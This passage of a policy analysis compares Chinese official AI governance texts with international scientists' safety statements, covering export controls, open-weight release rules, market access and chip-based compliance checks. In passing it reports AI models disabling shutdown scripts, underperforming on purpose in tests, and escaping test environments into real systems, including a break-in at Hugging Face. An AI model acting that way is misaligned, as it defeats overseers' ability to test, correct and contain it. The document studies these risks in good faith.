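Supporters of the controls say they were meant to buy time. Projections in Congress suggest that China will make a chip equivalent to the H200 in 2028, about four years after Nvidia began shipping the H200. Critics say the controls have driven China to build substitutes that will outlast the controls themselves. Kristy Loke, one of Graylin's co-authors, traces this effort to 2018, when Washington cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE. Within weeks, Xi told scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for". Graylin concludes that the policy is "working narrowly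 while losing ground more broadly".

That is a reasonable reading, but the evidence comes mostly from conversations. Chinese executives gain from telling American visitors both that the controls hurt and that they are futile, since each claim is a reason to lift them. Beijing has also caused part of the shortage. In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, apparently to support domestic suppliers.

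### China's own restrictions

China produces most of the world's refined rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment, and nearly all of its gallium, a metal used in chips. It has repeatedly taken advantage of that position.

| Chinese measure | What preceded it | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports, December 2024 | New American chip controls the day before | The United States |
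| Licences for seven rare earths and their magnets, April 2025 | New American tariffs | Buyers in all countries |
| Licences for foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, October 2025 | A wider American Entity List rule | Buyers in all countries |
| Block on Meta's purchase of Manus, 2026 | General rivalry over AI | An American buyer and the company's owners |
| Penalties for leaving Chinese supply chains, 2026 | Foreign efforts to depend less on China | Companies of any nationality |

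Of China's own export controls, the October 2025 package most closely resembled the American system. It required foreign companies to obtain a Chinese licence for some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the goods' value. It also set up case-by-case review of rare earths for advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. The package used two methods that China condemns, control over trade between foreigners and a security test for AI. Under a trade truce, China later suspended the package and the United States suspended its Entity List rule.

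China restricts technology as well as metals. In 2020 it added algorithms for personalized recommendations to its list of controlled exports, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok. Beijing also stopped Meta's agreed $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that Chinese engineers founded before it moved to Singapore. According to DW's *China tightens its grip on global business* (2026), China can now penalize a multinational for moving a factory out of the country or buying fewer Chinese components.

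The supply-chain penalties are the hardest to reconcile with China's official texts. The State Council Information Office's white paper condemns countries that sever supply chains and abuse "long-arm jurisdiction", the application of a country's own law to conduct abroad. A threat to punish a German company for choosing an Indian supplier looks very much like long-arm jurisdiction. The takeover ban is easier to defend, because many governments, including the American one, review foreign purchases of sensitive companies. Even so, an app that carries out office tasks counts as a national security interest only under a very broad definition.

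### Are they lawful countermeasures?

Beijing says it acts lawfully and in self-defence. China's Export Control Law of 2020 allows reciprocal measures against a country that abuses its own controls. In October 2025 the commerce ministry said its rare-earth rules were not bans and that it would approve qualifying civilian exports. A year later, the ministry responded to the federal order by promising "all necessary measures" to protect Chinese companies, Xinhua reported.

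In international law, a countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act by one state in response to another's unlawful act. It must target the responsible state, be proportionate and aim to end the original wrong. The gallium ban fits this fairly well, since it came a day after the American controls and applied to the United States, and China suspended it during the truce. One condition is still missing, because no tribunal has found the American controls unlawful.

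The April 2025 export licensing rules only partly meet the test. China imposed them in response to American tariffs, but European and Japanese carmakers also had to seek licences, and some factories stopped work for lack of magnets. The supply-chain penalties fail the test if they apply to companies from countries that have imposed no controls on China.

China can also say that its measures break no rule and so need no such excuse. For export restrictions, it would then probably have to rely on the WTO's security exception, as the United States does, and the argument about overstretching would apply to both countries. In 2014 the WTO rejected China's defence of earlier export duties and quotas on rare earths, which it had presented partly as conservation measures. China then removed them, which is to its credit, but its controls on these metals began before the American chip rules.

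In Beijing's favour, most of its broad export controls came after the American ones. None of them has so far kept a developing country from using a Chinese model, but that may change. In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities were considering tighter export controls on advanced models. Officials had already met large technology companies to discuss limiting foreign access to the most capable ones, according to Graylin and colleagues. Heads of Chinese AI laboratories told the visitors that they had felt no government pressure to stop publishing weights. They may not have heard of the plan, officials may disagree about it, or it may cover less than the reports suggest.

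China's motive affects whether the charge of inconsistency holds. Rebecca Arcesati wrote in DigiChina that it was unclear whether Beijing worried about unsafe models or about losing know-how to foreigners. Limiting models that could help someone build a biological weapon would be compatible with Xi's complaint about overstretching, because it would address a specific danger. But if the limit were meant to keep Chinese technology in China, it would be containment by China's own definition, and it would cut off countries that China has promised to help with capacity-building.

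## What do the scientists' statements say about development and access?

The scientists of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) favour sharing AI's benefits widely, and in 2023 they called capacity-building a key to managing risk. But the Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements together contain only five sentences on these two subjects. None of the four asserts an equal right to develop AI or objects to export controls. In 2024 the signatories even proposed making a country's access to global markets depend on its AI rules. Two texts that researchers wrote under Chinese institutions come much closer to China's official position, but a third omits it.

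### Sharing the benefits

The Oxford signatories' statement appears in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. Early in the statement, they called global action, cooperation and capacity-building key to managing AI's risks and to "enabling humanity to share in its benefits". In the Chinese version, humanity shares the fruits of AI development, which is slightly closer to official usage. The signatories also wanted advances in safety "shared widely". This is a smaller request than sharing AI's benefits, since a laboratory can publish its method for testing a model without giving anyone the model.

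The Beijing signatories went further in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wanted to stop the most dangerous technologies from spreading "while ensuring broad access to the benefits of AI technologies", and asked for multilateral institutions with enforcement powers to ensure that nobody crosses the red lines and that "benefits are shared broadly". Read literally, this would let an international body compel a country or company to share, which China's main official texts do not propose. The signatories probably meant something weaker, because they did not specify which benefits anyone would have to share.

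Both statements concern the benefits of AI, which a country can enjoy without developing AI itself. For example, a foreign company could satisfy the Beijing signatories' wish by letting a poor country's nurses use its medical model cheaply, even if the country's health ministry could not inspect or change the model. Chinese officials, by contrast, claim a right to develop AI as well as to use it.

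No statement in the series since March 2024 has given comparable prominence to sharing AI's benefits. The Venice statement that September called AI safety a "global public good", a term the Oxford statement had also used. Chinese officials apply almost the same term to AI itself. Premier Li Qiang told WAIC in July 2025 that AI should be an international public good, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The scientists' use fits the economic definition better, because one country can use a published technique for detecting deception in a model without leaving less of it for others.

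According to IDAIS's summary, the scientists in Shanghai asked developers to provide safety assurance, countries to agree on verifiable red lines, and researchers to design systems that are safe from the start. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization whose chief executive signed the statement, lists the same three requests. Neither summary includes a passage on distributing benefits.

Ministers and senior officials who met at WAIC a few days later emphasized different issues. China hosted representatives of more than 30 countries and international organizations, and its science minister, Yin Hejun, named technological monopolies and AI divides as major challenges. Concordia AI judged from the official account that the meeting was mainly about cooperation among Global South countries.

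The London signatories mentioned AI's benefits twice, each time as something that misuse could destroy. They warned that a serious catastrophe would ruin public trust in AI, as Chernobyl did for nuclear power, and so squander "AI's substantial societal benefits". This argument presents safety as a way to protect development, but leaves open who would enjoy the benefits if no disaster happened.

### Capacity-building

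The Oxford sentence is the only one in which IDAIS signatories use the term, and the Chinese version uses the same expression as Chinese officials, *nengli jianshe*. The signatories did not say whose capacity they meant or who would pay for it. The surrounding sentences are about safety research and governance, and near the end the signatories called for a global network of institutions devoted to both, so they probably meant the capacity to control AI more than the capacity to build it.

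Later statements propose measures that would build some capacity, but don't present them as help for poorer countries. In Beijing, the scientists asked for visiting researcher programmes, conferences and workshops. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), signed in Venice, proposed Global AI Safety and Verification Funds that would grow to a "significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development.

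The Venice funds could be very large. AI companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on research, so even 1 per cent would exceed the $100 million American pledge of 2024. A laboratory in Nairobi could presumably apply, because the signatories wanted the research to take place globally. But they reserved no money for developing countries. The funds would also pay for checking AI systems, so a health ministry could not use them to build a medical model.

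In London the scientists asked "leading AI jurisdictions" to develop their own ability to test advanced models for cyberattack and biological capabilities. This would strengthen countries that are already ahead, and the scientists made no matching request for countries with few engineers.

The other request comes closer to the official theme. In the English text published by Tsinghua AIR, the signatories urged governments to invest in defences against AI-enabled biological attacks, with particular attention to "regions where gaps in biosecurity capacity create shared vulnerabilities". This is the only one of the five sentences that singles out places with less capacity. The signatories' reason is mutual protection. An engineered disease that starts in a country with weak monitoring can spread unnoticed for weeks and then reach countries with good hospitals.

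A poor country would gain things such as laboratories and disease monitoring from this, but not AI. It might also benefit from the proposal that developers give "validated defenders" early access to models with strong cyber capabilities, so that the defenders can fix weaknesses before attackers find them. That would depend largely on who validates the defenders. A hospital security team in Lusaka needs this access as much as one in London does, but may find it harder to prove its credentials to an American company.

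### Equality between states

IDAIS signatories have not claimed equal rights for states in their Oxford, Beijing, Venice or London statements. They tend to ask more of more capable countries. The Oxford signatories gave governments, "especially of leading AI nations", the responsibility for preventing the worst outcomes. The London signatories gave leading AI jurisdictions, above all the United States and China, a particular responsibility for coordination.

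Poorer countries have long argued in climate talks that the largest polluters should do the most, so this approach is not hostile to them, but it does give them a smaller part in making the rules. The Venice signatories wanted an international body made up of national AI safety authorities, so a country without such an authority would first have to create one. By contrast, any state may join the World AI Cooperation Organization.

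The word "inclusively" in the Beijing statement is the closest the scientists' statements come to equality. The signatories wanted multilateral institutions to govern artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, "safely and inclusively". Inclusive institutions would presumably let smaller countries express their views. But a government can take part in them without having an equal right to develop the technology, and "inclusively" does not specify how much its vote would count.

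### Markets, chips and rivalry

Some proposals in the 2024 statements are in tension with China's official language on trade. The scientists wrote in Beijing that "access to global markets should be conditioned on domestic regulations" that meet global standards, with an international audit to determine whether they do. More than half of the signatories came from Chinese institutions and companies.

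Under the proposal, for example, states might agree that developers must register their largest training runs with a regulator. If an auditor found that a country had no such register, other countries would close some of their markets to it until it set one up. The signatories did not specify which markets, or whether the country would lose the ability to sell AI, buy it or both. They also did not offer extra time or help to a poor country that failed the audit because it lacked trained officials.

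Six months later, the Venice signatories presented the idea more cautiously. They wrote that states "can" enforce safety rules on one another through incentives and penalties, such as "conditioning access to markets on compliance with global standards", whereas the Beijing statement had used "should". The London signatories did not repeat the proposal.

Unlike American chip controls, conditional market access would apply the same standard to every country, including the United States, and an international auditor would judge compliance. China's 2023 complaint about "unilateral coercive measures" would therefore not directly apply. But the scientists were still willing to restrict trade for safety, and their proposal would let outsiders judge a state's domestic regulations, which is hard to reconcile with China's emphasis on sovereignty.

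The Venice signatories also mentioned "hardware-enabled mechanisms on AI chips". These are features built into a chip that could, for example, record how much computing a training run used, so that an inspector could compare the record with what the developer declared. The scientists listed them with independent audits and software logs as ways states might eventually check one another's safety claims. They did not propose using the chip features to enforce export controls, although a government could use similar technology to do so.

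Several other proposals would limit who can obtain or use a model. The Oxford signatories wanted developers to register models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. The Beijing signatories wanted governments to have "levers to stem distribution" of dangerous models. The London signatories would restrict the most dangerous biological capabilities and data to validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions, until better defences exist. In the 2024 statements "access" meant access to benefits or markets, but by 2026 it mostly meant access to dangerous capabilities.

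The Venice signatories asked governments to treat safety as an area of cooperation, "distinct from broader geostrategic competition on development of AI capabilities". They accepted that this competition exists but wanted to keep safety out of it. Chinese officials object to how the United States competes, and the 2023 initiative gives development and security equal weight in a single policy. The Oxford signatories had asked governments to "rein in reckless competition", but they were concerned about unsafe development. None of these passages names a country that obstructs another's AI.

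### Texts from Chinese-led settings

A new group, the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance (AIR Net), issued a statement on researchers' duties in November 2025 at a conference of the Alliance of International Science Organizations. The Alliance brings together scientific bodies in countries covered by China's Belt and Road Initiative. The network's chairs, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, have both signed IDAIS statements.

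AIR Net's *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025) gives researchers four roles: leading scientific thinking, guarding ethical boundaries, taking part in policymaking, and listening to and informing the public. It contains no claim about equal rights, capacity-building or export controls. Yet AIR Net's members include researchers from Brazil and Russia and others with roots in Turkey and Kenya, a broader range of countries than the IDAIS signatories usually represent.

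Two of the official themes do appear in a note about the network printed below the statement, where AIR Net lists "global capacity building, and inclusive sharing" among the subjects its members will work on. So the network's founders support both aims, at least in general terms, but did not include them in the joint position. The omission is only weak evidence of their priorities, because the statement concerns the conduct of researchers and hardly discusses relations between states.

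Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh also led a much longer text dated the same month, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). The World Internet Conference is a Beijing-based organization that holds an annual summit in Wuzhen, in eastern China. The report's third chapter, on inclusiveness, has a section headed "Ensuring the Equality of Development and Application of AI for All Countries". The last chapter uses Xi Jinping's phrase about building a community with a shared future for humankind.

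The paper criticizes countries that seek strategic advantage through "export controls and technological blockades". It argues that such measures have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. It adds that a zero-sum approach makes other countries less able and less willing to cooperate on safety. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London statements contain no such safety-based objection to containment. For support, the paper cites American think-tank papers on the tiered chip rule, which Washington had abandoned six months earlier.

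The passage does not show that everyone named in the report opposes export controls. The writing group came from Chinese research institutions and the conference's own staff. The contributors, some of whom supplied only comments, include people from Alibaba Cloud, the People's Daily website, Sri Lanka's computer emergency team and the University of Southampton.

In April 2026, Chinese scientific societies adopted still more of the official language. Xinhua's *Chinese scientific groups launch initiative on open, fair global AI governance* (2026) attributes the initiative to 16 societies affiliated with the China Association for Science and Technology, the official umbrella body for such groups. They include the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence and the China Computer Federation. In the opening paragraph of the Chinese text, the societies praise China's approach to AI governance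 and cite the government's 2023 initiative.

Jiang (2026) reports in *New initiative advocates for global AI governance* that the societies affirmed the equal right of all countries to take part in AI research and governance. They opposed "technological hegemony, academic barriers and unreasonable monopolies" and called for capacity-building with developing countries. This is a right to participate, which is narrower than a right to develop AI. It could cover, for example, a scientist attending a conference or helping to write a standard.

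The societies also addressed the dangers that IDAIS signatories discuss most. Jiang reports that they warned of loss of control, self-replication and the "autonomous escape" of AI systems, and made safety a minimum requirement for research. They published the initiative on 13 April, four days before the London dialogue began. The initiative covered both catastrophic risk and equal rights in one short text, which the London signatories did not attempt. But it comes only from Chinese organizations, so no foreign scientist had to agree to it.

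In September 2025 more than 200 former heads of state, diplomats, Nobel laureates, scientists and AI company staff signed a wider petition, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, according to The Verge's *A ‘global call for AI red lines’ sounds the alarm*. They asked for an international agreement on things AI should never do, such as impersonating a human being or copying itself. The call does not address development, access or trade restrictions, even though diplomats and politicians signed it.

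A year later, CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect, three organizations that work on AI safety and governance, published the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. They opened with the danger that advanced AI could escape human control, then listed threats to security, large-scale manipulation of people (including children) and violations of human rights. Unequal access to AI is not among these dangers.

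### The statements compared

In the table below, a theme is absent if no clause in the text supports it, mentioned if it appears in a clause or sentence mainly about something else, and central if it has its own heading or recommendation. The last two columns count only objections, so a proposal to restrict trade does not count as a mention. The table also includes the government's 2023 initiative for comparison.

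| Text | Sharing benefits | Capacity-building | Equality between states | Objection to export controls or similar limits | Objection to blocs, monopolies or blockades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS Oxford, October 2023 | Mentioned | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| IDAIS Venice, September 2024 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
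| IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 (from summaries) | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| IDAIS London, April 2026 | Absent | Mentioned | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| AIR Net, November 2025 | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| World Internet Conference, November 2025 | Central | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned | Mentioned |
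| Chinese scientific societies, April 2026 | Central | Central | Central | Absent | Mentioned |
| *Official: Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023* | *Central* | *Central* | *Central* | *Central* | *Central* |

The rule applies equally to a two-page statement and a long report, although the report has far more room for side issues. The Shanghai row is less certain than the other IDAIS rows because it relies on a summary, which can omit a minor clause. The World Internet Conference row is based on that report's chapter headings and opening analysis, so "mentioned" may understate the report's coverage of capacity-building.

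A more generous reader could count the Beijing statement's researcher exchanges and the Venice statement's research funds as capacity-building, and the Beijing statement's word "inclusively" as support for equality. That would raise the number of mentions in the five IDAIS rows from four to seven, out of 25 cells, without making any cell central.

### The size of the gap, theme by theme

The scientists' statements come closest to China's official texts on sharing benefits. The Oxford and Beijing signatories endorsed this aim in words that Chinese diplomats could accept, and no statement in the series opposes it. But the signatories did not explain how sharing would happen, and the aim faded from the statements after March 2024.

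Chinese officials and IDAIS signatories differ greatly on capacity-building, though more in emphasis than in principle. The officials have made it the subject of a UN resolution, an action plan and a treaty organization. The signatories have used the term once, and have since asked for capacity mainly to test models, study safety and defend against attacks. The London clause on biosecurity would help poorer regions, but China's AI training programmes do not emphasize that field.

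Equality between states does not appear in the IDAIS rows, although Chinese officials, the World Internet Conference's authors and the Chinese scientific societies all treat it as central. The IDAIS signatories base a country's responsibilities on its capabilities and do not discuss its rights.

The gap is wider still on export controls. The Oxford, Beijing, Venice and London IDAIS statements contain no objection to them, and the 2024 proposals on market access would create a new kind of trade restriction. Even the Chinese scientific societies, which opposed technological hegemony, did not single out export controls in the version Jiang reported. Of the nine non-government texts in the table, only the World Internet Conference's report contains an explicit objection to them.

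The IDAIS statements also do not mention blocs or monopolies. They share some ground with the official Chinese texts, since the Oxford and Venice signatories worried about competition between countries and developers and wanted cooperation to continue despite it. But the signatories did not accuse any group of countries of holding others back, which is the core of the official Chinese complaint.

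## Does the development agenda conflict with the safety agenda?

The development and safety agendas conflict on three issues: open-weight models, market access and the use of chips to check compliance. Well-designed rules could settle most of the conflict over open-weight models and part of the one over market access. The conflict over chips will be hard to settle while the United States and China are fighting over the chips themselves. Chinese official texts still give more space to development than to safety, but the share on safety grew sharply between July 2025 and July 2026.

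### How much of the official texts concerns safety

The table below sorts the numbered items in the last two WAIC documents by their main request, which gives a rough measure of the weight each aim receives. Development covers building AI, spreading its use, supplying inputs such as data, and helping poorer countries. Safety covers preventing accidents, misuse and loss of control. The other items concern energy, jobs, culture, technical standards and international institutions.

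| Main subject | 2025 Action Plan | 2026 chair's statement |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 8 actions | 6 paragraphs |
| Safety | 1 action | 4 paragraphs |
| Other | 4 actions | 5 paragraphs |

Safety's share rose from 8 per cent in 2025 to 27 per cent in 2026. Another reader might count the items on data and standards as safety, which would close the gap between safety and development in 2026 but leave development far ahead in 2025. The 2025 figure also understates how much the plan covers safety, since seven of the other twelve actions mention it in passing. One of these calls for regular safety assessments of AI in public services.

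The requests also became more specific. In the single safety action of 2025, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked for risk assessment, testing and more interpretable AI, but did not mention human control. A year later, in the chair's statement carried by Jiemian, the hosts wanted AI to "always" remain under human control. They asked leading companies to develop AI prudently and add guardrails to their models. They also wanted clear limits on the authority of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks largely by themselves.

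In *New Coordinates for Global AI Governance, Read Through a Single Statement*, Yao (2026) argues that the chair's statement gives development and security equal weight. The statement's split of six paragraphs to four is not quite equal, but it is much closer to equal than eight to one.

### The shift of 2026

In his July speech, Xi said that with AI "advancing at a staggering speed", governments must keep refining their measures against loss of control, as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Rebecca Arcesati wrote in DigiChina that this was Xi's first known reference to loss of control of AI specifically. He had raised the danger in January, but at a Politburo study session on future technologies in general. In September he urged safeguards again at the White House, while Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of The Business Times' *'Under human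 control'* (2026).

Other Chinese officials had given similar warnings. MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, also quotes Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN. In 2023 Zhang told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to press a stop button.

Chinese regulators have developed the idea that AI might escape human control in three versions of an AI Safety Governance Framework. In the first, from September 2024, they could not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In the second, a year later, they added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. TC260, a national standards committee, released the third on 14 September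 2026 under the guidance of the internet regulator, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes AI as already showing signs of improving itself at an accelerating pace. The committee asks whether humans could lose control of the speed and direction of that process. It also cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, performed badly on purpose in tests, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. Yet one sentence in the framework's principles gives development and safety equal weight and then calls innovative development the "first priority".

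The committee also lists American-style export controls as a safety risk under the heading of supply-chain safety, accusing "individual countries" of using technology monopolies and export controls to cut off chips, software and services. Classing export controls as a safety risk is easier in Chinese than in English because the word *anquan* means both safety, as in preventing accidents, and security, as in protection from enemies. An official who calls for AI *anquan* may therefore be concerned about a model that doesn't follow instructions or about an American embargo.

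The strongest warning came on 16 November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to Meet the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance"), published under the name Qing Yuan, described signs that frontier models were escaping human constraints. It warned that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, models might develop goals that people did not expect and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

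Qing Yuan's essay then turns to development, citing World Bank figures that a few rich countries have 87 per cent of large models and 91 per cent of the industry's venture capital. It also argues that export controls erode trust between major powers, which delays joint risk assessment and talks on military AI. On this account, containment is an obstacle to safety. The argument is plausible, since companies rarely show their weaknesses to a government that is trying to hold them back. But it also gives Beijing a reason to postpone safety cooperation until Washington changes its trade policy.

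### Do the words mean the same thing?

Arcesati doubted in July that China's leaders were worried about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. She noted in DigiChina that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. She thought an essay published in the Party's top theory journal the day before Xi's speech implied a broad idea of human control that included preserving people's own judgement.

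There is good evidence for her caution. The Straits Times reported that the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, which is a concern about foreign attackers. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), by the commentator Zhong Yan on the *Qiushi* website, responded to an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Zhong took the danger seriously but blamed American market-led policy, and closed by opposing the overstretching of national security.

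China's priorities are another reason for doubt. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's research institute, judged loss of control over human-level AI to be very severe but unlikely soon. It therefore ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said in May 2026 that the government had raised the subject but had not "made up their mind". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable.

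The September framework addresses part of this doubt. It covers resisting shutdown and hiding abilities from testers, which foreign alignment researchers also study, so TC260's experts and the IDAIS scientists are discussing the same problem. It is less clear that China's leaders would slow development because of this problem. jacquesthibs points out that the *Qiushi* essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view. Xiaomeng Lu told DigiChina that China still places only modest requirements on foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build applications.

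### Open weights and dangerous capabilities

In his July speech, Xi told his audience to "seize this rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source" (quoted in The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open*, 2026). The London signatories feared that malicious users would obtain dangerous capabilities, and noted that open release is irreversible.

TC260 warns that users can remove or weaken the safeguards in an open model, and that the developer cannot fix every copy. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders can hardly audit them.

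The danger has become more concrete. *从技术变革到全球治理* ("From Technological Change to Global Governance", 2026), by the commentator Zhou Li, reports that Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on a test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities, higher than any other model, including Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. But defenders also need capable models. Hugging Face used an earlier GLM model to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful, The Straits Times reported.

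Beijing also has selfish reasons to keep weights open. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* describes open models as a hedge against American chip controls, a stimulus for China's own chip industry and a way to spread Chinese technical standards. A general ban on open release would therefore undermine these aims as well as China's reputation for generosity.

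A release rule that applies only above a capability threshold would avoid most of this loss. Before publishing a model, the developer would test how much it could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The test would have to include versions with the safeguards removed, since anyone who downloads the model can remove them. The developer could publish a model that stayed below the threshold. For a more dangerous model, the developer would either offer access only through its own servers, where it can check users and close accounts, or delay publication while defenders fixed the weaknesses the model had found. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system of this kind, in which developers release a model openly only when there is credible evidence that they can contain its risks.

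The threshold should depend on capability rather than size. A limit of one trillion parameters would cover Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, but exclude GLM-5.3, which has 743 billion and the record score on the vulnerability test. A low-income country's health ministry would lose very little under a capability rule, because a model that answers nurses' questions doesn't have to be good at breaking into computers.

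The weak point of a threshold for open release is measurement. The American think tank CNAS (2026) warns that without reliable tests some models will be misjudged, and that an open model cleared by mistake will spread worldwide. A developer can later release a model that was wrongly withheld, but cannot recall one that has already spread. Regulators should therefore set the threshold low at first and raise it as testing improves, even though this will hold back some harmless models.

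China seems to be moving towards such rules. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* reports that officials discussed options ranging from light registration to keeping the most capable models in the country. In autumn 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a staged release of GLM-5.3, new curbs on Kimi's use for cyberattacks, and new Chinese AI export controls that, in its view, did not mean the end of open weights.

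A rule aimed at safety would restrict dangerous capabilities for Chinese users as well as foreigners. Under such a rule, the development and safety agendas conflict mainly over how the restrictions are designed, and they conflict in principle only for someone who insists that every country must be able to download the most dangerous models.

### Market access and technology barriers

In 2024, the IDAIS signatories proposed making access to global markets depend on compliance with safety standards. In the 2025 action plan, by contrast, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs wanted countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers". In an essay excerpted on *Qiushi*'s website, Qing Yuan rejects a single regulatory template and defends each state's right to choose its own model of governance.

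In practice, China accepts safety conditions on trade, but it objects to foreigners writing those conditions and judging whether they are met. Chinese companies must pass a security assessment and register before offering many generative AI services to the public. World Trade Organization rules also let governments keep out unsafe products, provided their safety requirements are not a disguised way to protect local companies.

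Some official proposals could help here. In the chair's statement, the WAIC hosts suggested international trade rules for AI and mutual recognition of standards, Jiemian reported. Under mutual recognition, a Chinese laboratory could test a model once against an agreed standard, and Brazil or Germany would accept the result. The World Internet Conference's 2025 expert report went further, proposing UN-centred safety evaluations and emergency procedures that could include halting a model's deployment, according to Concordia AI.

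The 1987 Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer shows how to make trade conditions acceptable to poorer countries. Its members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that had not joined. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and a fund added in 1990 helped them pay for it. China joined in 1991. An AI agreement could give a country without trained auditors time and money before any market closed to it.

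Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more detailed design in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An international organization would certify whether a country regulates AI adequately, much as international audits assess national aviation authorities. Members could then refuse goods made with AI in uncertified countries and stop exporting inputs such as specialized chips to those countries. China might accept the audits if it helped write the standards and they applied equally to the United States. It would find the chip restrictions much harder to accept, because they would turn export controls into a penalty that members could impose collectively.

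This conflict is therefore partly one of principle. Even if negotiators agree on fair standards, longer deadlines and mutual recognition, they must still settle whether outsiders may overrule a government's judgement that its own AI is safe. China's idea of sovereignty suggests that it would object, and the United States would probably resist too.

### Checking compliance through chips

Suppose the United States and China agreed to notify each other before any training run above a certain size. Each would want to know whether the other was cheating. One way to check would be the kind of chip feature that the Venice signatories mentioned, which would in effect be a tamper-proof meter for computing.

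Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told a Chinese newspaper that monitoring advanced AI chips internationally might be easier than policing nuclear weapons, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI与Anthropic前研究员离职警告* (2026). Few factories can make such chips, and a large data centre is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a town.

Politically, however, chips are among the worst places to start. The US Congress has considered using similar technology to enforce export controls. The Chip Security Act of March 2026 proposed embedding tracking technology in chips, according to AI Central. In July 2025, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied installing. TC260 now lists chip backdoors among AI's safety risks. To Beijing, an American-designed meter could look like the hazard the framework tells companies to avoid.

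Export controls also discourage Chinese developers from declaring all their computing, because a full declaration might reveal the foreign partners that give them access to advanced chips, and the US government could then cut those partners off. Stricter controls give developers more to lose by telling inspectors the truth. Meanwhile, Huawei's share of Chinese computing is growing, and its chips will not contain American meters.

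Engineers could remove some of these objections. Both countries could publish the meter's design, inspect each other's versions and leave out location tracking and remote switches. The inspectors could belong to an international body forbidden to share data with export-control officials. Governments could also begin with checks that need no special chips, such as visits to data centres and records of electricity use, though these are less precise.

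Checking compliance does not conflict in principle with developing AI. The obstacle is a lack of trust, which better engineering can only partly fix. An agreement would probably first need a political promise from both governments not to use safety inspections to find new targets for sanctions.

### Exchanging access for restraint

Several proposals would make the two agendas support each other by offering technology in exchange for safety commitments. Their usual model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, the treaty recognized their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and members able to share equipment and knowledge agreed to do so. The five recognized nuclear powers, including China, also agreed to negotiate on disarmament.

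The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes its right to technology conditional on restraint, whereas the equal right to develop AI that China asserts has no such condition. An AI treaty on the same model would attach conditions to that right. A country could still demand computing power, models and training for its people, but it would have to register large training runs and keep dangerous models from public release.

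Cullen O'Keefe adapted the idea in *Chips for Peace* (2024), named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Members would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of safe systems widely and work together to keep other states from building dangerous ones. O'Keefe intended the United States and its allies to lead, so China would probably see it as another exclusive group.

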